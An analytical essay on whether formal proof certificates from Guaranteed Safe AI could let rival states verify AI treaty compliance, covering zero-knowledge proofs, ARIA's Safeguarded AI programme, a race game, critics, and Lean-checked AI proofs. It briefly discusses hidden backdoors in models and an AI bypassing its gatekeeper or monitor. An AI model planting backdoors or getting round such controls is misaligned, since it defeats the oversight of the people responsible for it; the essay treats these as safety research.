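# Proof certificates from Guaranteed Safe AI as evidence between treaty partners

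## What a proof certificate says and what a treaty partner would have to accept

A proof certificate is a file containing a formal proof, or data that stands in for one, that a simple program can check, so the recipient need not trust whoever made it. Certificates come from formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish that a program, chip or control system meets its specification. Engineers already use formal verification where failures are expensive, for instance in chip design and communication protocols. In 2024 a group of AI researchers proposed building AI systems that come with proofs of their safety, a programme they named Guaranteed Safe AI, and suggested that rival states could check such proofs with little trust in one another. A state receiving a certificate would need to know what the proof establishes and how much of what the treaty forbids the proof does not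 cover.

### Proof and testing

The number n² + n is even for every whole number n because it equals n × (n + 1), and one of any two neighbouring whole numbers is always even. This one-line proof covers every case, whereas testing a million numbers without finding an exception leaves the rest unchecked.

Formal verification does the same for machines. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need nearly 600 years to try them all. A proof that starts from the circuit's design covers them all at once. A neural network's inputs may form a continuum, which no list of tests could exhaust. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital model that predicts a patient's risk from reported symptoms, where a typo or a synonym should not change the prediction. Local robustness makes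 this requirement precise: the network's answer stays the same for every input within a small distance of a given input. Testing some of those inputs cannot establish that the answer stays the same for all of them.

Testing still provides some evidence of safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the paper that defined the programme, considers a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is then probably below one per million miles on similar roads. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a car that fails on average once per million miles would still complete a million miles without failure more than a third of the time. People may also start to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them, so the roads may not stay similar. The paper also cites work on backdoors,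 which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour that a developer can plant in a model and that a tester has no practical way of finding without knowing the trigger. Backdoors may be a remote worry between a company and its customers, but a state testing a rival's system would have to take them seriously from the start.

### The form of the claim

The safety proofs that Dalrymple and colleagues propose show that a system S meets a safety specification P in a world model M. Both M and P are mathematical. M describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and P defines which outcomes are acceptable. Often nobody can prove that failure is impossible, so the proof instead gives an upper limit on its probability. For example, it might show that, under M, the probability that S violates P is at most one in a million per year.

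Some claims need no world model. For example, the claim that a chatbot never prints a phrase from a given list concerns only the program and its outputs. Proving that the chatbot never gives advice that injures anyone requires a model of people and their circumstances, because the outcome depends on what people do with the advice. Since nobody can predict human behaviour accurately, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a modeller may instead specify a set of possible behaviours and require the proof to hold for all of them. Two states would then have less to argue about, but the proof would be harder.

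The model may also be wrong. Suppose the proof covers n steps, and there is reason to believe that the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The specification then holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a thousand steps, that is about 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. The proof is the same in both cases, but ε is an estimate of the model's accuracy, and two rival states may well estimate it differently.

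### Finding and checking

Finding a formal proof is harder than checking one, just as finding the two factors of 8,633 takes longer than multiplying 89 by 97. A formal proof is a chain of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules. Its author has to search through an enormous number of possible chains, which may take years or fail altogether. A checker only has to compare each step with the rules.

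*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example that shows what a certificate can look like. A computer that wants to open a connection sends a greeting and waits a random time of up to 63 ticks for a reply. If none comes, it tries again with up to 127 ticks, then once more with up to 255, and then gives up. The claim to prove is that it never waits forever. One certificate for this is a rule, called a ranking function, that assigns a whole number to each waiting state: the ticks left on the current attempt, plus 128 if the second attempt is still to come, plus 256 if the third is. The number starts at 447 or less, and every tick or retry lowers it by at least one. It cannot fall below zero, so the waiting must end. Finding the rule takes some ingenuity, but checking it means going through the possible steps and confirming that the number falls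 each time.

Because checking is so mechanical, the checker can be a small program, and its verdict does not depend on who wrote the proof or how. Dalrymple and colleagues put its size at a few hundred lines of code. The idea appeared earlier in computer security, where Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* described how a computer could accept a program from an untrusted source. The program arrives with a proof that it obeys a safety policy, and the computer checks the proof before running it. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) had the receiving side define and publish the policy first. That order would matter between states too, since a state that let its rival write the policy could receive a valid proof of whatever suited the rival.

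The receiving state has to trust the checker. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* presents a proof-carrying system with under 2,700 lines of trusted code, few enough for a sceptic to read in full. A state that distrusted that code could write its own checker from the published rules and run it on its own machines.

A missing certificate is much weaker evidence of breach than a valid one is of compliance. Berrang and colleagues' method never certifies a system that violates its specification, but it may fail to certify a system that meets it. A state that cannot produce a proof may be in breach, or it may have a compliant system for which nobody has yet found a proof.

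### Proving something about a secret

A treaty partner has to see how the system works to check the connection example, and a state will not want to give a rival the design of a military or commercial AI system. Cryptographers have two tools for this problem.

A commitment is a short cryptographic value that fixes a secret, such as a neural network's weights (the numbers it acquired in training), without revealing it. The declaring state feeds the weights and a new random number into a public function and publishes the output. The function must be *hiding*, so that the output reveals nothing about the weights, and *binding*, so that nobody can feasibly find different weights that produce the same output. The random number prevents a rival who suspects particular weights from confirming the guess by running them through the function. The state can later open the commitment by revealing the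 weights and the random number, and anyone can then recompute the value to check that it matches. The state can also prove claims about the committed weights without ever revealing them.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secret data behind it. ZKProof, a community that maintains a reference document on the subject, gives the example of a customer who proves that she is an adult without disclosing her date of birth. Another example is a mathematician who proves that a theorem has a proof without showing it. Three guarantees define such a system. Completeness means that if the statement is true and both sides follow the procedure, the checking side accepts. Soundness means that even a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the checking side of a false statement, which protects the state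 that receives the proof. Zero knowledge means that the checking side learns only that the statement is true, which protects the state that sends the proof.

Berrang and colleagues combine these pieces in a scheme where the specification is public, the system is secret, and the prover publishes a commitment to the system. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the prover knows a system that fits the commitment and for which the certificate is valid. However, the certificate is public and can leak information about the system. The ranking rule above contains the numbers 128 and 256, from which a reader can work out how long the second and third attempts last. In the extreme case, the specification or the certificate determines the whole system, and the cryptography protects nothing. Berrang and colleagues describe choosing specifications and certificates that avoid this as an open problem.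 They also promise secrecy only against a checker who follows the procedure but tries to learn secrets from what it receives. ZKProof's reference calls for secrecy against a malicious checker, which is the safer assumption about a rival.

### Verification between states

In a treaty, verification means something looser than proof. A panel of government experts reporting to the United Nations (2007) defined it as collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying with its obligations. International inspectors may gather the evidence, but the panel left the final judgement to the states, which need to reach it early enough to respond to a violation.

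The evidence comes largely from the party under suspicion. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that states will try to demonstrate their compliance to each other while looking for ways around the rules. It calls such a state a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for a party that cheats whenever it expects to get away with it. Verification therefore has to deter cheating as well as detect it, and it also lets honest states show that they are honest. Nobody in the field expects certainty. George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, defended the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 1988 by testifying that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but that the treaty's layers of procedures were good enough to do the job.

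Even a fully compliant declaring state has secrets it would want to keep. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would reveal how his security apparatus worked, which foreign powers could then use against him. One of the main reasons the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol is that effective checks could expose trade secrets in the civilian biotechnology industry. Because compliant states also have reasons to refuse inspection, the checking state cannot tell from a refusal alone whether the other side is hiding a violation or an unrelated secret. Harack and colleagues call this conflict between openness and secrecy the transparency-security tradeoff. They add that a mechanism that demonstrated compliance and revealed nothing else might escape the tradeoff entirely, which is why zero-knowledge proofs are attractive.

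### Five questions for the checking state

Before it relies on a certificate, the checking state has to answer five questions.

1. Is the proof valid? A declaring state might send a proof in which one step assumes the very thing it was supposed to establish.
2. Does the specification capture safety? A DNA synthesiser that provably never makes any sequence on a list of pathogens will still make a dangerous sequence that is missing from the list.
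3. Does the world model match the world? A controller for a power grid may be provably safe on the assumption that no two lines fail together, until a storm brings down two.
4. Is the certified system the one running? A data centre could prove a property of one set of weights on Monday and load another set on Tuesday.
5. Are there undeclared systems? A state may offer a flawless certificate for one laboratory and say nothing of another.

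Mathematics alone answers only the first question, and even that answer depends on two conditions. *What the Proofs Assume*, from the developers of the formally verified operating-system kernel seL4, explains that the logic must be consistent and that the checking program must have handled this proof correctly. It considers both failures very unlikely and advises readers who worry about the proof to worry about its assumptions instead.

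A certificate shows that a system or an action satisfies the formal specification, but not that the specification was the right one (Gabbay, 2026, *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*). A specification can even be satisfied vacuously. *Containment Verification* (2026), a paper on proving that software keeps an AI model's actions within set limits, describes a case in which the proof succeeds and every automatic audit passes while nothing monitors the running system for safety. Dalrymple and colleagues note that where "harm" is too vague to formalise, engineers substitute something measurable that usually accompanies it, and this substitute tends to stop tracking harm once somebody optimises for it. In a treaty, the declaring state has a strong incentive to optimise this way, by building whatever serves its purposes and still fits the wording.

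The seL4 developers' list of assumptions shows how much a careful proof can take for granted about the physical world. The proof assumes that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, that nobody has tampered with it, and that about 340 lines of low-level ARM code and some 1,200 lines of kernel startup code are correct. The confidentiality proof does not cover leaks through timing. An ordinary user of seL4 can accept all this because the user owns the computer and has no wish to sabotage it, but a checking state would have to accept it about a computer that someone else controls.

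There is a similar gap between the certified system and the running one. The safety theorem in *Containment Verification* holds for a formal model of the software, and no proof extends it to the running Python program's timing, concurrency or hardware. Attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips they ran on. A commitment narrows the gap somewhat by tying a proof to one set of weights, but it does not tie those weights to a particular machine.

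A certificate covers only the systems a state chooses to declare. Harack and colleagues describe an asymmetric burden of proof, in which a state can easily show what a declared team is doing but can hardly show that no other team exists. They think the finite supply of computing hardware helps somewhat, because the more of it a state accounts for, the less remains for secret projects, provided the state is not also making chips in secret. Some treaties let inspectors demand access to undeclared sites. The United Nations panel considered such inspections useful, but only if states are willing to request them, know in time where to look, and arrive before the evidence is gone.

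## The proposal: Guaranteed Safe AI and Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The proposal that rivals check proofs about each other's AI systems grew out of a plan for them to build one system together. David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes online as davidad, published that plan in a 2022 blog post, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He wanted an AI system that could end the period in which advanced AI threatens a global catastrophe, without causing one itself.

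### One system with many owners

In the Open Agency Architecture, stakeholders' representatives first agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation. AI services then draft mathematical models of the world from scientific data, and people review the drafts much as programmers review one another's code. Other AI services help the stakeholders express their wishes in the same formal language. A training process searches for policies (rules that determine what the AI does in each situation) that score well under different weightings of those wishes. A verified simulator checks each policy for ways it could go wrong.

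A program that Dalrymple calls a "bargaining solver" then calculates how much each stakeholder would gain from each candidate policy. It picks one that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative would make one stakeholder better off without making another worse off. If the choice involves a random draw, the solver takes its random numbers from a public source that anyone can verify. The stakeholders then receive reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it, and they decide whether to deploy the policy, perhaps by a weighted majority vote.

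They need not agree on everything in the model. Software tracks who has reviewed each part, where stakeholders defer to one another and where they agree to disagree. The model is also a set of probability distributions, and a guarantee has to hold for all of them. If one state puts the chance that a power line fails in a given year at 1 per cent and another at 3 per cent, a proof that holds for every value from 1 to 3 per cent satisfies both. However, a set wide enough to include every suspicion a hostile government holds may leave no policy that anybody can prove safe.

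Dalrymple rested the plan on four hypotheses:

- People can build and understand a world model accurate enough for the task.
- Some list of features that people can understand would make humanity's survival very likely, as long as the AI keeps all of them near zero.
- Computers will be able to prove limits on what an AI policy does in the model, and soon enough to matter.
- An AI that works to a time limit, perhaps of some decades, will not lock in its choices for good.

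He thought that if any of these failed, the failure would show before deployment, so the attempt would not end in catastrophe. That is plausible when nobody can find a proof, but less so when every reviewer has overlooked the same danger, because the proof would then succeed and the review would find nothing wrong.

Under this plan, every state would belong to the coalition that approves the model, the specification and the policy, so none would receive a certificate from a rival. Dalrymple expected a coalition to form because every member would gain from it, but rivals would have to place an extremely powerful technology under joint control.

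### The Guaranteed Safe AI paper

By 2024 Dalrymple had stopped using the name Open Agency Architecture, and in a paper with Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and twelve others he set out a broader family of approaches called Guaranteed Safe AI. Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell and Tegmark credit the British government's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park with showing them how similar their research agendas were.

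By Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, a guaranteed safe system needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which supplies the guarantee. The specification should encode how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover all of the system's future effects that are relevant to the specification, and should err on the side of caution where feasible.

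The guarantee may be a proof certificate, but the definition also allows weaker kinds, including an estimate that converges on the right answer as the computer runs for longer. A state checking another's compliance can test a certificate on its own machines, but to test a converging estimate it would have to repeat the computation, which would require the system itself.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

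| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made | Natural language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
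| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Test templates that a program fills in at random |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | Logic at the top level, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that make the system fail |
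| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that an AI wrote and people audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything that people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7 with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
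| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | Level 9 with a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" sorts the approaches on each scale into those that belong to the family, those that may qualify depending on the details, and those that fall short. Level 0 falls short on every scale, because a system at that level lacks either a component or the guarantee. For the verifier, the threshold for strong guarantees is level 8, so ordinary testing fails however thorough it is. Where the verifier produces a formal proof, level 9 is enough, because people only need to understand the short program that checks the proof.

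A rival state would probably rank the levels differently. A specification at level 4 depends on neural networks that represent concepts such as harm, and if the declaring state trained those networks, the checking state has no good way to know what they classify as harm. Hand-written rules for limited properties are one level lower, but both governments can read them. Level 7 is out of reach between states that disagree about what people want. A rival state would probably rank world models differently too, since causal models that experts from both countries have audited would be worth more to a treaty than a better predictor that neither side can inspect.

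Dalrymple and colleagues argue that certificates would help parties who distrust one another to cooperate, because every party can audit the specification and the certificate then shows, with minimal trust between them, that a system conforms to it. They cite nuclear arms control as a precedent, where states ratified several treaties largely because each could verify that the others were not turning nuclear activities to military purposes. The precedent shows that verification makes agreement easier, but it is weaker support for verifying by proof, because nuclear inspectors rely heavily on measurements of sites and materials. The argument also requires that every party can audit the world model, which may contain facts the declaring state wants to hide, such as the weak points of its power grid.

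One of the paper's eight worked examples, an AI system that manages a data centre, comes close to a treaty clause. Its specification includes legal limits on computing power and the detection of attempted breaches. The world model describes how the centre allocates its resources on cryptographically secured hardware, so it needs no theory of human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues also list simpler products that could come sooner, including AI hardware that provably works only in a permitted location, expires after a set time or obeys a remote off-switch. They suggest that operators could deploy a system for a limited period and shut it down unless it passes verification again. A treaty could renew certificates on the same schedule.

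### A game in which rivals choose safety

In February 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, published the plan for a programme that Dalrymple would direct. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed to build a gatekeeper, a verified component that lets an AI system's proposed action through only if the action is shown to meet the specification. The programme would demonstrate the gatekeeper on a task such as balancing an electricity grid.

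The programme had three parts: tools for writing models and checking certificates, machine learning to find proofs and train verifiable systems, and applications. Dalrymple wanted the first part to be open-source and largely free of patents because he saw it as the platform for a "global assurance mechanism", which many parties could use to verify that one another's AI systems comply with internationally agreed norms. He noted that even parties who distrust each other might check the guarantees through zero-knowledge proofs, which take a substantial but falling amount of computation. The machine-learning part would stay secret, since its results could also help people misuse AI. A state outside the project could therefore check certificates easily but might struggle to produce them. A later revision of Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* proposed joint workshops and information-sharing with foreign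 partners. It also widened the range of acceptable verifiers to levels 7 to 9, which admitted some estimates whose only guarantee is that they converge.

Dalrymple uses a two-player game to argue that rivals would take this path. Each player chooses either "mainstream" AI development or the safe design, which uses superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until the acute danger has passed. One of them then wins the race. A player gets 1 for winning with unconstrained AI that turns out well, and both get 0 if there is an accident.

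Dalrymple sets the probability of an accident at 50 per cent under mainstream development and 0.6 per cent under the safe design. A player who chooses the safe design against a mainstream rival wins only 5 per cent of the time. A player who loses to unconstrained AI gets a tenth of the winner's value, while one who loses to a safe design gives up at most 1 per cent, because Dalrymple assumes that whoever builds a safe design will share the benefits.

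The safe design has a price, which depends on how long the restrictions last and how much the restricted systems earn. Suppose they earn a fraction α₀ of what unconstrained AI would earn for T years, and everything after that. If value a year from now counts for γ times as much as value today, the share that the safe design retains is

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ.

Dalrymple takes γ from an interest rate of 5.33 per cent. In his worked example, the restrictions last ten years and α₀ is 16.9 per cent. Since γ¹⁰ is about 0.595, the safe design retains 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 0.66, of the full value. The table gives the expected value to a player for each pair of choices.

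| | Rival chooses safe design | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player chooses mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If both players choose mainstream, there is a 50 per cent chance of an accident. Otherwise each is equally likely to get 1 or 0.1, so each player's expected payoff is 0.28. A player who races against a safe rival wins 95 per cent of the time but still faces the 50 per cent accident risk. The racer's expected payoff is 0.51, nearly all of it from winning without an accident, and the safe player's is 0.08.

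A player does better by matching its rival's choice, whether that is safety (0.66 against 0.51) or racing (0.28 against 0.08). Both players choosing safety and both racing are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together and each settle for a hare if they doubt the other.

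The cooperative equilibrium disappears if safety takes too long or returns too little. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer joint safety to a joint race, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. With a longer delay the game becomes a deadlock, where both prefer the race. Dalrymple thought people in 2024 saw the safe path as taking 30 years and returning 3 per cent, which makes the game a deadlock. He hoped a successful programme would persuade them that it takes 13 years and returns 6 per cent, which would make it a stag hunt.

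He summarised the conditions for cooperation as a delay under 15 years and a return above 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's potential value. Cooperation would also require a global scientific consensus that the path is feasible and that the resulting systems could eventually defend humanity against rogue AIs. The two numbers are approximate. With his parameters, a return of 5 per cent allows a delay of about 14 years, and a delay of 15 years needs a return of nearly 9 per cent.

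Even in a stag hunt, each side has to trust the other. If p is the probability that the rival chooses safety, then safety is the better choice when 0.66p + 0.08(1 − p) > 0.51p + 0.28(1 − p), or when p is above about 57 per cent. At 13 years and 6 per cent, the advantage of joint safety shrinks, and p has to be above about 87 per cent. Certificates could help raise p, but a state that certifies one system while building an unconstrained one elsewhere has still chosen mainstream development. The game doesn't model cheating or its detection, so it shows how much confidence the players need but not how certificates would produce it.

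The result also depends on both players fearing an accident. Dalrymple's 50 per cent represents the least confidence either way under a particular mathematical rule, and is not based on data. If a government put the accident risk below about 34 per cent and accepted the other numbers in the ten-year case, it would do better by racing against a cooperative rival. No certificate for a safe system could change its mind, because the disputed risk is that of systems without certificates.

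### Faster AI and a narrower programme

The programme changed course in November 2025. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the capabilities his machine-learning team was supposed to develop would soon arrive by default. ARIA stopped selecting that team shortly before applications closed and decided to expand the tools for modelling and checking. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. These connections once ran over dedicated wires and now run over the internet.

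He later became the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann succeeded him as director. In May 2026 Ammann reported in a new thesis for *Safeguarded AI* that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and the £18 million originally meant for machine learning would go to the tools instead. Dalrymple's cooperative equilibrium depended on a global scientific consensus, so under the new thesis the programme gives up, at least for now, one of the conditions for rivals to choose safety together.

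The new thesis also lists transferring proofs between organisations as an open problem. Ammann writes that a proof is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it". Someone who did not produce the proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question, and may need to check it without seeing sensitive information. She points to zero-knowledge proofs, confidential computing (hardware that shields data while a computer works on it) and research on software supply chains, but concludes that all of these still need adapting. Her examples are a regulator who accepts a company's safety case and a team that builds on another team's verified component. Both can usually sue, audit or stop buying, while a rival state has far fewer remedies.

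### The critics, with a rival as the reader

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024), Dickson objected that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal method to show that bugs in the onboard software would not cause a failure, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. By one analysis, about four-fifths of the total risk on Mars missions comes from causes other than programming failures. Dickson adds that the most concerning AI threats involve human bodies and minds, which scientists cannot model precisely and for which they lack the starting data.

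Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, made a related point in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said that with a world model and a specification, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time working out directly which dangers to worry about.

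Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies that a model can be true without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees needs far less data than one that predicts the temperature itself. She applies this to one of Dickson's examples, a newly designed virus. Dickson thought only a simulation of whole human bodies over years could settle whether such a virus is harmful. Ammann would check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells and reject any virus that might be able to enter them. She concedes that this would rule out some useful gene therapies and that the full scheme is too hard for current technology.

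Her answer shows how a cautious model can avoid the need for precision, but the model is cautious only about the dangers it includes. Dickson had also mentioned that someone could insert a harmful sequence directly into human DNA with gene-editing tools, and a test for entry through the cell surface would miss that. Colleagues would treat this as an oversight to correct in the next version, but a checking state has to consider that the declaring state, which knows its own programme better than any outside reviewer, left the gap on purpose. The criticism that the difficulty moves into the world model is therefore stronger between rivals than it was in the original debate. The best remedy is to let the checking state add its own assumptions to the set of models that the proof must cover.

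It is disputed whether any useful proof would survive such additions. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that sound approximations can be cautious and still informative. He also complained that advocates cite well-understood, closed settings to argue that the method is feasible, but future AI in general to argue that it is important. Ammann herself thinks the approach suits power grids and supply chains better than chatbots, because language is too open-ended to specify. This is less of a problem for a treaty, since negotiators can choose what to limit. They could start with properties that need only a small model of the world, though these may not be the ones they care about most.

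One of Hatfield-Dodds's objections mostly does not apply to the proposal. He argued that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for formal tools to verify usefully. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper, agreed that verifying today's large models is unlikely to be practical, but said that the proposal does not depend on it. The gatekeeper checks the actions the AI proposes, and the AI's inner workings can stay opaque. For DNA synthesis, he proposed that a biosafety board draw up a list of safe sequences and that the machine refuse everything else. A gap in this list would only block a harmless order, whereas a gap in a list of banned pathogens could let a dangerous one through. Two states would have to agree on the board, but they would not need to agree on a theory of human biology.

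However, the gatekeeper helps only if the AI cannot bypass it. According to Omohundro, a proof about the software is enough against an attacker who can reach a machine only through its digital channels. Defending against one who can tamper with the machine itself requires a physical model of the device, which he acknowledges goes beyond common practice today. A state that hosts its own certified system can open the case, replace the chips or run a second copy without the gatekeeper.

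Dickson raised the same difficulty when he asked how anyone would know that the machine in the proof is "the one sitting in front of us". Ammann answered that cryptographic authentication could tie a certificate to a system, with help from special hardware that enforces rules on AI chips, and accepted that people would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with that hardware. The certificate would then depend on the chip being secure, much as it already depends on the science behind the world model being right. Of all the criticisms, this one gains the most force when a rival is reading the certificate, and Ammann still listed it among the open problems in her thesis a year later.

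Ammann's other safeguard also works less well between treaty partners. She proposes a monitor that compares the running system with the world model and switches the system to a safer mode if the two diverge. A domestic operator has good reason to act on the alarm, but under a treaty the monitor would be in the declaring state, which might prefer to silence the alarm.

Her strongest case for certificates between states concerns a much smaller claim, that a computing cluster used no more than an agreed number of operations to train a model. A developer could prove this, perhaps without revealing anything else. Tests of the finished model could not give a rival the same assurance without the release of a lot of sensitive data. Dickson's doubts about simulating human bodies and minds do not apply to this claim, and Hatfield-Dodds's complaint about open-ended domains barely applies. The checking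 state would still need to trust the hardware that counts the operations, and the proof would not cover undeclared clusters.

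## Proofs accepted without trusting their author: AI-written mathematics and verified drone software

Mathematicians now accept proofs from authors they have no particular reason to trust. In 2026, AI systems proved famous conjectures faster than anyone could read the proofs, and many mathematicians believed the results because a proof checker had accepted them. Some years earlier, engineers had proved an operating-system kernel correct, and the US military put it on a drone and a helicopter and paid hackers to attack both aircraft. Mathematics is the easiest case for a certificate because a theorem has no physical parts. The aircraft show what else people need when the certificate concerns a machine.

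### Two results that people believed before reading the proofs

In the late 2000s the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis stated a conjecture about polynomials that, if true, meant quantum computers had no exponential advantage over ordinary ones on yes-or-no questions about random data. When a quantum computer looks at a string of bits T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T. According to the conjecture, at least one bit always has an influence on such a polynomial of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the polynomial's variance and d its degree.

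The influence of a bit is the squared change in the polynomial's value when the bit flips, averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example of 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃. Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes the value by 0.2, but only in the half of inputs where x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, work out which remaining bit is now the most influential, and repeat until the unread bits hardly affect the answer.

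In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein posted a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, then withdrew it because a colleague had found an apparently fatal flaw in one lemma (Aaronson, *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*). An AI system from the startup PSI (Physical Superintelligence), running an unreleased Anthropic model, later produced a complete proof on the third day of its run. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because the proof checker Lean had certified it and human experts had gone through it and understood it. Those experts included four researchers who had proved a special case that August.

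The second result had less human reading behind it. A polytope is a solid with flat faces in any number of dimensions. In the early days of linear programming, Hirsch suggested that in a polytope with d dimensions and n faces, n − d edges are always enough to get from any corner to any other. A cube, with three dimensions and six faces, needs at most three. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded Hirsch's limit by only 5 per cent. That left open the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that some polynomial in n and d limits the number of edges. Gil Kalai ran a public online collaboration in 2010 that failed to settle it. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a disproof, which Kalai (2026) welcomed in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*.

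Huiberts said in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that she had not looked at the proof but believed the result because it had a Lean certificate. Nobody could have confirmed it by experiment. An AI system told her that the smallest counterexample the proof constructs has a number of dimensions that would take 10¹⁹ zeros to write down.

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman argued that believing a result because Lean accepted it is "basically an appeal to authority". This criticism applies to a reader who knows only that a certificate exists, but not to a government that runs a checker its own engineers wrote.

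### How Lean checks a proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Lean as the proof assistant most popular among mathematicians. Lean is based on type theory, which Bertrand Russell introduced to keep paradoxes out of mathematics. A programming language gives every value a type, such as number or text, and may not allow a number to be added to text. In Lean, each mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. For example, a proof that n² + n is even for every n is a function that takes any n and returns a proof for that n. Checking the proof means confirming that the function has the type that represents the statement.

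Lean relies on one small component, the kernel, to decide whether a proof is valid. An author may write a proof by hand, with automated tools or with an AI system, and mistakes in those tools do no harm because the kernel must still check everything they produce. In the lecture notes *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) consider this arrangement a natural fit for AI. Lean can also export a proof for other programs to check. Its developers point sceptics to checkers written in Haskell, Scala and Rust, and add that anyone can write their own.

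A proof in Lean may rest on axioms, statements that the kernel accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean needs at most three. The first lets a proof treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, and the second does the same for objects that a mathematician has chosen to regard as equivalent. The third is a version of the axiom of choice, which selects an object from any non-empty collection. A single command lists every axiom behind a theorem, so an author cannot hide an added one. Rute (2025) advised on a forum for Lean users that every extra axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". Under its *Zero-Axiom Policy*, a NASA JPL software project uses no axioms beyond these three.

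The axioms a proof depends on can change even when its text does not. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line theorem that used two of Lean's three standard axioms under one release and all three under the next, because Lean's library had changed. Two of the site's 26 proof files no longer compiled under the newest release. Two governments would therefore have to agree on the version of the checker as well as the text of the theorem, and on when to upgrade.

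The list also leaves out assumptions that an author doesn't state as axioms. The author of a proof about a power grid could define a grid as a network in which no two lines fail together. The list would then show only the usual three axioms, and only someone who read the definition would find the dubious assumption.

### A false proof that passed two checkers

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Lean's kernel and nanoda, the main independent checker, both accepted the disproof, but it was invalid. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel had failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition. Nanoda did check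 that part, but the copy in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug that its maintainers had already fixed in a newer version. The disproof exploited both bugs. Lean's developers, whom de Moura leads, issued a repair within an hour of the report.

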